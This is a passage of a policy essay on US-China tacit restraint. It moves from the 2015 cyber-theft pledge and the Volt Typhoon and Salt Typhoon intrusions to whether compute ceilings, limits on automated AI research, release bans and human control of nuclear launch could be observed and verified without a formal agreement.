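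The monthly number of active compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. These figures cover all 262 compromises, not just the American ones. They must also count an intrusion in every month it lasted, because five months at 60 would otherwise exceed the study's total. The drop could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often, stayed for less time, or both.

Most of the decline came before the pledge. It began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. FireEye noticed a further drop just before he arrived, and suspected that Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity during the trip.

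The intrusions continued afterwards. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three of them broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group returned to an American software company it had first entered in 2012 and looked at files on navigation projects without copying them.

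Porter, who worked for FireEye, gave the pledge more credit a year later. He said thefts of American intellectual property had declined steadily before September 2015 and then dropped rapidly to nearly zero. He also cited an internal FireEye study of companies doing genetic research, a priority in China's five-year plan. It found that Chinese hackers targeted them much less after the pledge. The two accounts may be compatible, since a hacker can enter a network without stealing trade secrets. But FireEye's own report had described the agreement as only "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

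### Why did the hacking fall?

The pledge cannot have caused a decline that started more than a year earlier, but American pressure might have. The indictment of the five officers came in May 2014, just before the decline began. Many Americans had dismissed it as a gesture, since China was never going to hand the officers over. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken it much more seriously.

Publicity alone seems to have achieved less. In February 2013 Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Yet the monthly count was still between 60 and 70 in 2014, according to *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016). Washington was also in a weaker position to complain after Edward Snowden leaked documents about its own spying in 2013.

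Xi had his own reasons to rein in Chinese hackers. He was bringing the army's scattered cyber units under central control and prosecuting officials who used state resources for private ends. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted that the deal would work, suggested that American accusations helped Xi by showing him what his subordinates were doing. He described this as cooperation more than coercion. If Goldsmith was right, Xi had pledged to do something he already wanted to do, much as the Cold War exchanges often involved weapons that a government was about to retire. The pledge would have been easy for him to keep but would have lasted only as long as his priorities stayed the same.

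The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Segal quotes Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official, as saying that "you don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". Some had moved on to other targets. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

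Greater stealth is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Porter admitted that FireEye could have missed some intrusions, but he doubted that theft on the old scale could have continued without any victim or security company noticing. More than half of the 500 largest American companies were FireEye customers. The firm also found no coordinated change in how the Chinese groups worked, and one group had used the same tools against chemical companies for two years. FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had no commercial reason to report less hacking.

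The decline was probably real and owed more to American pressure and Xi's reforms than to the pledge. The pledge may still have helped keep the numbers down afterward.

### How the pledge came apart

In October 2017 American and Chinese officials reaffirmed the pledge. The next month US prosecutors charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. In the indictment, the prosecutors said one of the men had stolen Trimble's trade secrets in January 2016, about four months after the pledge was made, but they did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft.

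American accusations then became part of a trade war. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China's government was still supporting commercial hacking. President Trump used this and other findings to justify tariffs on Chinese goods from that July. In December prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies between about 2006 and 2018. American officials said the theft broke the 2015 commitment.

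It is hard to say how much the trade war contributed. It gave Washington a reason to publicise violations and Beijing less reason to avoid them, but the Trimble theft happened a year before Trump became president. The pledge had not failed completely. In February 2018 Clapper's successor, Dan Coats, told Congress that Chinese hacking continued at "volumes significantly lower" than before September 2015.

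### Intrusions that the pledge did not cover

Since the 2015 pledge, the two Chinese hacking campaigns that have alarmed Washington most have come from groups that security researchers call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Neither campaign would clearly have broken the pledge.

Volt Typhoon has been entering critical infrastructure on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases, since mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Its hackers often "live off the land", using a network's own administrative tools and so leaving little malware to find. The intrusions have not caused any power cuts or other outages.

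Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies and intercepted officials' texts and calls, according to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says the breach may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. However large the breach was, it was the kind of spying the pledge allowed.

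In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a separate rule that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The fact sheet on Xi's visit welcomed the group's report. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish 2026) reports that all UN members, including China, have repeatedly affirmed the rule.

The rule is voluntary, and it prohibits causing damage but not preparing to cause it. Most of the Cold War's unwritten rules similarly limited the use of a capability but not its possession. A hacker who could shut down a water plant but has not done so has not broken the rule, so China can claim to respect it while keeping its hackers inside American utilities.

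### A warning in Geneva

For years Chinese officials denied any connection with Volt Typhoon or blamed it on criminals. In December 2024 they met officials of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva. According to Taiwan News, a senior Chinese cyber official, Wang Lei, indicated there that the intrusions were a result of American military support for Taiwan. The Americans took this as a departure from the earlier denials, and a former US official called it a "tacit admission and a warning to the US about Taiwan". The Wall Street Journal revealed the meeting in 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with it.

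The Journal called the Chinese remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. Everything public about the meeting comes from the American side, and people in the room may have understood the remarks differently. Still, a hint would have made sense for Beijing. Secret access to a power grid can be useful in a war, but it cannot deter anyone who does not know about it. By hinting at it in private, China could threaten the United States without publicly admitting that its hackers were in civilian utilities.

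This was tacit bargaining, but China was not offering restraint. If the Americans understood correctly, China was signaling that the intrusions would continue as long as the United States supported Taiwan. The United States was unlikely to end that support in exchange for safer water plants.

### Accusations in both directions

China says the United States does the same thing. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that China's foreign ministry repeated the charge in August 2026 and said the Americans had also prepared to disrupt the centre. The ministry added that Washington had never responded.

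In May 2026, after discussing hacking with Xi in Beijing, President Trump told reporters, "What they do, we do too," according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). Asked about Chinese hackers in American infrastructure, he said it was "very possible" but that he would like to see the evidence. He did not say whether American hackers had entered Chinese utilities. But the 2015 pledge rested on the claim that the United States did not do what it wanted China to stop, and Trump made no such claim about infrastructure.

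Meanwhile the intrusions continued. In October 2026 researchers at Lumen, an American telecoms company, described how Volt Typhoon reaches its targets through chains of hijacked home routers and other devices. The FBI had broken up an earlier network of such devices in 2024. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers can now build a new chain in less than two minutes and stay connected for about four hours on average. Lumen had warned hundreds of victims, including water, energy and rail companies, but its lead researcher, Michael Horka, said this was not "a complete census". AI is also reducing the work that hacking takes. CSIS notes that in November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers linked to China had used AI in a largely autonomous campaign against 30 organisations and got into several.

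### Could anyone tell who was responsible?

Investigators have traced many intrusions to China, although sceptics in 2015 expected the pledge to fail because hackers can hide their identity. Porter explains that a hacking group attacks many victims over the years and reuses some of its tools, servers and people, so patterns emerge. A group that spies on Chinese dissidents in California, parliaments in South-East Asia and the US government probably works for Beijing.

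Private companies did much of this work, and unlike intelligence agencies, they can publish what they find. Porter thought this helped the pledge survive its first years. Without public evidence of a general decline, American politicians could have treated every ambiguous break-in as proof that China was cheating. He also thought companies should only inform governments and let them decide whether a rival had broken its word. One weakness of relying on these companies is that FireEye, Microsoft and Lumen are all American, so Beijing has little reason to accept their findings.

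On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized websites belonging to two hacking platforms. It said a Chinese company ran the platforms for clients including China's military and civilian intelligence agency, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). Two days later the department revised its statement to make clear that the well-known organisations it had named were targets, as The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026) reported. China had already dismissed the original statement as a smear.

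The case also shows why it is harder to attribute a hack to a government than to a country. FireEye's 72 groups probably included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the state directed all of them to the same degree. A theft by a contractor broke the 2015 pledge only if the government had ordered it or knowingly supported it.

### A limit that depended on motive

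The pledge's definition caused more trouble than attribution did. The pledge banned theft with a commercial purpose, but investigators can seldom tell what a thief will do with a stolen file. FireEye's example was navigation technology, which could serve China's army or its companies equally well. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, made the same point in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). "No gas" was a clear rule because soldiers on either side could recognise gas, whereas a ban on commercial theft depends on a purpose that only the thief knows. The same uncertainty surrounds American accusations that Chinese firms have copied US AI models.

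Vish, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a rule for infrastructure that avoids this problem. The United States would treat the presence of foreign hackers in civilian utilities as unacceptable, whatever their intentions. This is a better focal point than a ban on damage, because finding intruders on a utility's network is enough to establish a violation.

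Vish's rule would still be hard to apply, because it covers only systems with no value for spying, and Volt Typhoon's targets are hard to sort that way. Horka said in *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) that the group also stole documents on military operations, and he saw its work as both espionage and preparation for conflict. Hackers who can return within minutes could also leave a network for an inspection and come back afterwards. And if the United States has similar access in China, it would have to give that up too, which the 2015 pledge never required.

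### Threats that Washington did not carry out

The 2015 pledge followed a specific threat that China had reason to believe. Since then, Washington has often put other goals first. Vish gives Russia as an example. In 2021 President Biden warned Moscow that he would act if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs, which lock victims' computers and demand money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States used its sanctions to punish the invasion, and by 2023 the gangs were again attacking American infrastructure.

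According to CSIS, the Trump administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon in December 2025 because officials feared endangering its recent trade truce with China. The United States cannot easily answer Chinese hacking in kind, so its penalties nearly always put other interests at risk.

Poor relations explain part of the failure. The trade war made the pledge less valuable to both sides, and the danger of a war over Taiwan makes access to American infrastructure more valuable to China. Relations were better in 2026, when Trump visited Beijing in May and Xi visited Washington in September, yet Volt Typhoon was still active that autumn. Better relations had also made the United States more reluctant to impose sanctions, since they could endanger the trade truce.

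## What limit on AI could each side recognise and watch?

A tacit limit on AI would have to avoid the main weakness of the 2015 hacking pledge, which depended on hidden motives. Both governments would need to arrive at the same limit without negotiating it, and each would need some way to tell whether the other had exceeded it. The main candidates are capping training compute, not fully automating AI research, not releasing dangerous models, and keeping nuclear launch under human control. How likely these are to work depends heavily on what Washington and Beijing can find out about each other on their own.

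### What a government can find out alone

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because their chips give off enough heat to require unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site may cover only 2,000 square metres, yet it has an array of cooling towers, while only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

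The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research, so intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a determined government might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that investigators would have trouble finding an underwater data centre, or one that was otherwise hidden and tightly secured.

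Private analysts already do some of this monitoring in public. *Google Omaha*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips, draws 237 megawatts for its computers and cost $9 billion. The estimates are based on satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI admits that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it, or how much. Chinese sites are probably harder to assess, since outsiders have fewer local filings to read.

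Public images are also useful because governments can discuss them without exposing their spies. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* reports that private researchers found a new field of Chinese missile silos, which the US military then all but confirmed. The military had probably known about the silos for a long time. Commercial satellites could together photograph every spot on Earth every few hours, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

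Chip sales are a second line of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15% of the total. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. Some of these may be in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

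Governments can also read each other's published papers, test each other's released models, trace money, track hiring, intercept messages and recruit spies. Only hundreds or thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a government that moved many of them into a secret project would have to explain their absence.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys dozens of ways to check what a country is doing with AI. Many of the most informative ones need that country's cooperation.

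| What a government wants to know | What it can use alone | What needs the rival's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite and infrared images, power lines, spies | Declarations, inspections |
| How many AI chips the rival has | Sales records, money trails, smuggling investigations | A chip registry, inspectors who count chips, chips that report their location |
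| What the chips are doing | Spies, leaks, intercepted messages | Monitoring devices, re-running a sample of the work |
| What an unreleased model can do | Spies, leaks | Tests on hardware that both sides trust |
| What researchers are working on | Published papers, hiring, spies | Interviews with staff |

Inspectors could start counting chips within a year if both governments wanted them to. Chips that reliably report their own location are at least two years away, and the most versatile tamper-proof monitoring devices might take two to five years. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, and they trust satellites only for very large sites, perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips. Without inspectors, tacit restraint would have to rely mostly on the middle column.

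### What stays hidden

From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Power use is a weak clue, because a developer could slow its training to disguise it. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity on average, while serving customers uses 20%. Slowing the training to 20% would make it take twice as long, which a government might accept.

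An unreleased model is even harder to observe. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The trained parameters, or weights, of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rival that it had deleted every copy.

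Better algorithms are perhaps the hardest thing to observe. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A country that secretly found a better training method could train a more capable model on the same chips, with no visible change to its data centres.

### A ceiling on training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of basic calculations a training run performs. No particular number of FLOP is an obvious ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that set strict ceilings. One sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest.

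Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Existing models have already passed it, including DeepSeek-R1, which they put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. "No bigger than today's largest model" might be a more natural stopping place, but many companies do not publish their figures, so neither government could be sure where the limit was. The SALT II ceilings became a stopping place without being a natural one, and a number that came out of US–China talks might do the same, even if nobody signed it.

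A loose ceiling would be much easier to watch than a strict one. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. At that speed, a secret site would need the following time to reach each ceiling:

| Ceiling | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
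| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the strictest ceiling in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. To break the loosest ceiling in a reasonable time, a country would need close to 100,000 chips, which it could try to split among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 linked sites, each with 5,000 chips and using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They expect training across linked sites to become practical, and think a government would gladly pay 30% extra for the secrecy.

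Better algorithms would also make the ceiling less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the same drop will take about 20 months. The two governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling to stop the same abilities, and each reduction would cover smaller and less visible sites. It is hard to see how they could agree on a changing number without talking. A compute ceiling might therefore work as a tacit limit for a year or two, if both sides wanted to slow the largest projects, but it would be a poor basis for a long pause.

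### No fully automated AI research

"No fully automated research" is as simple to state as "no gas", but companies automate research one task at a time, and AI already writes a good deal of their code. There may be no clear moment when a company crosses the line, and the two governments could easily disagree about whether it had. They could instead require a person to approve every new training run. That rule is clearer, but approval could become a formality without the rival government knowing.

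A breach would be very hard to detect. The company would use chips it already had and would need fewer people, so rivals would lose the usual clue, a change in hiring. They might notice only when much better models came out, and even then they could not be sure of the cause.

This may also be the limit that matters most. Barnett worries that a model able to do AI research could make rapid progress just by running, without a large new training run that a government could detect. He argues that governments that want to keep the option of restraint should stop anyone from building such models, because controlling them afterwards would require monitoring even small groups of chips. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and Thiergart, and some of his colleagues want to halt development for decades. But his point about detection applies even if the goal is only a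 modest slowdown.

### No release of dangerous models

Publishing a model's weights is the easiest breach to see, because the rival government can download the model the same day and test it.

Deciding which models are dangerous is difficult. Barnett notes that tests often miss important abilities and that nobody has a good way to turn test scores into a level of risk. The two countries might find it easier to agree on one narrow danger, such as serious help with making biological weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries develop shared standards for open models in that area. A ban on publishing the weights of any top model would be easier to recognise, but it would mainly hurt companies that publish theirs, such as DeepSeek, and a limit that burdens one side more than the other is harder to enforce.

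Retaliation would also be nearly useless. A country can answer a nuclear test with its own, but it would gain nothing by answering one dangerous release with another. Still, neither side would be much tempted to cheat, because a model that helps terrorists make a weapon also threatens the country that released it. Each government could also keep its most dangerous models for its own use, so the limit would be relatively easy to keep but would do little to slow the race.

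### Human control of nuclear launch

A rule that a machine must never decide to launch a nuclear weapon sets an obvious limit, and the two governments have already settled on it. Scher and colleagues mention a 2024 US–China understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. The limit is less clear when a person makes the decision but relies on AI to make it. For example, a president who has five minutes to act on an AI system's warning may have only nominal control.

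Outsiders could not see a breach, because it would consist of software inside a nuclear command system, one of the last places a government would let foreigners inspect. But leaders have little reason to let software make the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The main exception would be a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wanted its weapons to fire anyway. The rule probably depends more on self-interest than on monitoring, and it does not limit AI development.

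### When monitoring reveals too much

Governments that can see little of each other's AI work from outside could allow inspections, but states seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason states keep arming, since a state could always prove its honesty by admitting inspectors. However, an inspector who can rule out cheating may also learn things that would help their own side win a war.

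In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded yet, the other state catches it with probability τ. Complying earns the first state a reward of up to S, and being newly armed is worth G more than being caught and punished. Leaving aside discounting and the cost of the effort, cheating does not pay if

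[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG.

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the rival catches the attempt. The right side is the expected gain. If λ is 10%, τ must be at least 22% when G is three times S and at least 56% when G is six times S, so a more valuable prize requires closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that the watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements. They find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

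Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman call these "closed" deals, and tacit restraint almost always has to take this form.

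Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be most intrusive when what is being limited is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, and a training run can be all three. Monitoring could also expose valuable secrets, because an inspector who reads enough code to confirm that a run is small may learn how to train models better. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such inspectors might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, and note that the secrets might be out of date within months or a couple of years. Even a list of data centres could help a rival sabotage them.

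The theory treats arming as a waste that both sides would like to avoid. But frontier AI also earns money and may help with medicine and science, so a country that held back would give up more than it saved. This reduces the reward for complying, so a deal would need more monitoring.

Some checks would reveal much less than others. An inspector who counts chips learns little about how a company trains its models. Another option is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer questions in text, but they could not easily train a large model together, and inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be less risky where private companies own the sites and the press already reports a lot about them. That describes the United States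 better than China, though American companies may have more secrets worth stealing.

### Does hidden cheating punish the honest side?

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, thinks the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that when cheating is hard to detect, a limit binds only the side that keeps it. Its main examples are the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. By the time Japan left the naval system in 1934, the other members had spent years designing fleets around its limits. The institute thinks limits on AI would be harder to check, because AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage and an honest research programme looks just like a dishonest one.

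The objection to formal agreements also applies to tacit ones. R Street warns that other countries could catch up if the United States volunteered to limit its AI companies. One advantage of tacit restraint is that a government can drop the limit as soon as it suspects cheating, without a notice period or a legal argument. But the government also has fewer ways to confirm its suspicion.

The naval example supports R Street less well than the biological one. Japan left openly, and the others could see this but were slow to respond. Coe and Vaynman draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same period. They argue that the limits on large warships were the most successful of their time because everyone could check them. Tonnage was only a rough measure of a navy's strength, as the size of a country's largest data centres is of its AI programme.

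Rivals could therefore choose a limit because they can see it, such as a halt to building data centres above a certain size. The risk, as happened with SALT II, is that countries build up whatever the limit does not cover. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's power to rise by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity grows four and a half times as Google installs better chips. A cap on megawatts would slow that growth without stopping it. It also would not limit algorithms, automated research or the use of existing chips.

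Monitoring also doesn't have to be perfect. In Gan's model, a moderate chance of timely discovery was enough to deter a secret project, and a cheater that spread its chips over dozens of small sites to avoid satellites would lose some speed. This reply is strongest when the cheated state would still have a long time to respond. If a small hidden lead could be decisive, even a modest chance of missing it might be unacceptable, and R Street would have the stronger argument.

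Governments could also tell each other more. Barnett proposes that the United States and China share the locations of major data centres and what their unreleased models can do. Scher and colleagues would add advance notice of large training runs and a confidential yearly report, excluding weights and algorithms, on the most important systems. A government could lie in these reports, but at some risk. If Beijing gave Washington a supposedly complete list of its large sites and an American satellite then found another, Washington would have much better evidence of bad faith than the building alone could provide. Sharing information about capabilities is riskier, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found that two rivals who learn they are evenly matched may race harder.

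R Street does not object to information sharing, and favours crisis channels and voluntary norms. The channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is narrower than Barnett's proposal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes it as a way to report AI incidents that threaten national security. It would share news of accidents but not of progress. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

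## Is China holding back, or being held back?

Chinese AI companies might release the same models on the same dates whether their government chose to slow them or they could not get enough chips. Soviet analysts faced a smaller version of this problem in 1986, when the United States scrapped submarines that it said were due for retirement anyway. The problem is harder for Washington because its own export controls cause much of the chip shortage that makes Chinese restraint difficult to see.

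### How little a slow year proves

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China is deliberately restraining its AI companies, and Chinese progress then turns out to be slow. A restrained China would have a slow year 90% of the time. But an unrestrained one would have a slow year 80% of the time, simply for lack of chips. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the analyst's new belief:

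(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.82 ≈ 22%.

The analyst has learned almost nothing from the slow year about whether China was holding back. If chips had been plentiful, an unrestrained China might have had only a 10% chance of a slow year, and seeing one would have raised the analyst's belief that China was holding back to about 69%.

| What the analyst sees | Likelihood if China is restrained | Likelihood if it is not | Belief afterwards |
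|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, chips scarce | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Slow progress, chips plentiful | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Fast progress, chips scarce | 10% | 20% | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that while chips are scarce, a fast year is much stronger evidence than a slow one. One fast year nearly halves the probability that China is holding back, whereas one slow year barely raises it. Five slow years would raise it to only 31%, even if each counted as independent evidence. They wouldn't, because the same chip shortage would contribute to all of them.

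China might also be slow because it has priorities other than raw capability. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete in other ways, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's policy focus. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) thinks China prioritizes low-cost, widespread use of AI. A government with those priorities might act the same way whatever the United States did, in which case its slower pace would not be tacit restraint and an American slowdown would not encourage it.

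### The shortage in late 2026

US export controls on advanced chips date from October 2022 and have tightened since, though not steadily. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, but the US government banned it in April 2025. By January 2026, however, the government had set terms for selling China the H200, whose performance is almost ten times the threshold in the controls, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

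In November 2026 Washington tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting American chips in other countries. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that existing centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears buyers will pass them on.

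This rule mostly affects the largest models. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a site just under the threshold could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days but would need 42 years for 10²⁷.

Estimates of the gap in compute vary, but all are large. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one and says American models are six to nine months ahead. The gap in new production is wider. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That is probably why China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia (Blablová and Rahman, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on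 compute*).

China's chip shortage can limit a single project less than national totals suggest. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. If China concentrated its chips in one place, it could therefore train one very large model even while well behind in total. The same paper warns that a frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

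The new rule may already be affecting schedules. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive in mid-2027. If that happens, an observer unaware of the rule could mistake the delay for caution.

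In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan said that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, were short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. So even if the United States lifted its chip export controls, slow Chinese progress could still be due to a lack of money rather than deliberate restraint.

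### Kimi K3 and the dispute over copying

The strongest evidence that China is not holding back is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat the best American models on some tests, including a website programming test. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which would make K3 the largest open model near the frontier. Within about 48 hours of the release, demand had nearly reached the limit of what the company's chips could handle, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers.

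So Moonshot was short of chips and pushing as hard as it could, which resembles the last row of the table. Moonshot's ambition doesn't establish what Beijing's policy is, but a government that wanted to hold back would have to restrain companies like this one, and Beijing let the release go ahead.

Some Americans think Moonshot got there partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Before the May 2026 summit, a White House memorandum accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and called for the government and AI companies to share more intelligence about them (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). By July, Moonshot faced allegations that it had improperly extracted abilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia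 chips to develop K3 (Yu, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Bessent then suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that such proposals showed double standards and "AI hegemonism" (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). US agencies have since accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. But analysts also credit Chinese engineers with making better use of the chips they have (Osmonbekov 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

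If the accusations are true, they are evidence against restraint, because a company that copies a stronger model is trying to catch up. But copying makes slow progress harder to interpret. One of The Business Times' sources said that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for its GLM-5.5 model partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

Copying could mislead Washington in another way. If Chinese companies depend on American discoveries as heavily as the follower in Gan's model does, an American slowdown would slow them too after some months, without any decision in Beijing. Washington might mistake this for a reply to its own restraint, much as it misread the Soviet pause in anti-satellite tests in 1971.

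### What would tell the two apart

To tell whether China is choosing to hold back, we need evidence that a chip shortage cannot explain, starting with what China does when it can get more chips. It had that chance in 2026. By the time of the May summit, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or some 750,000 in all. As of 25 May, Nvidia had not delivered any. President Trump said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to", and that it wanted to develop its own chips.

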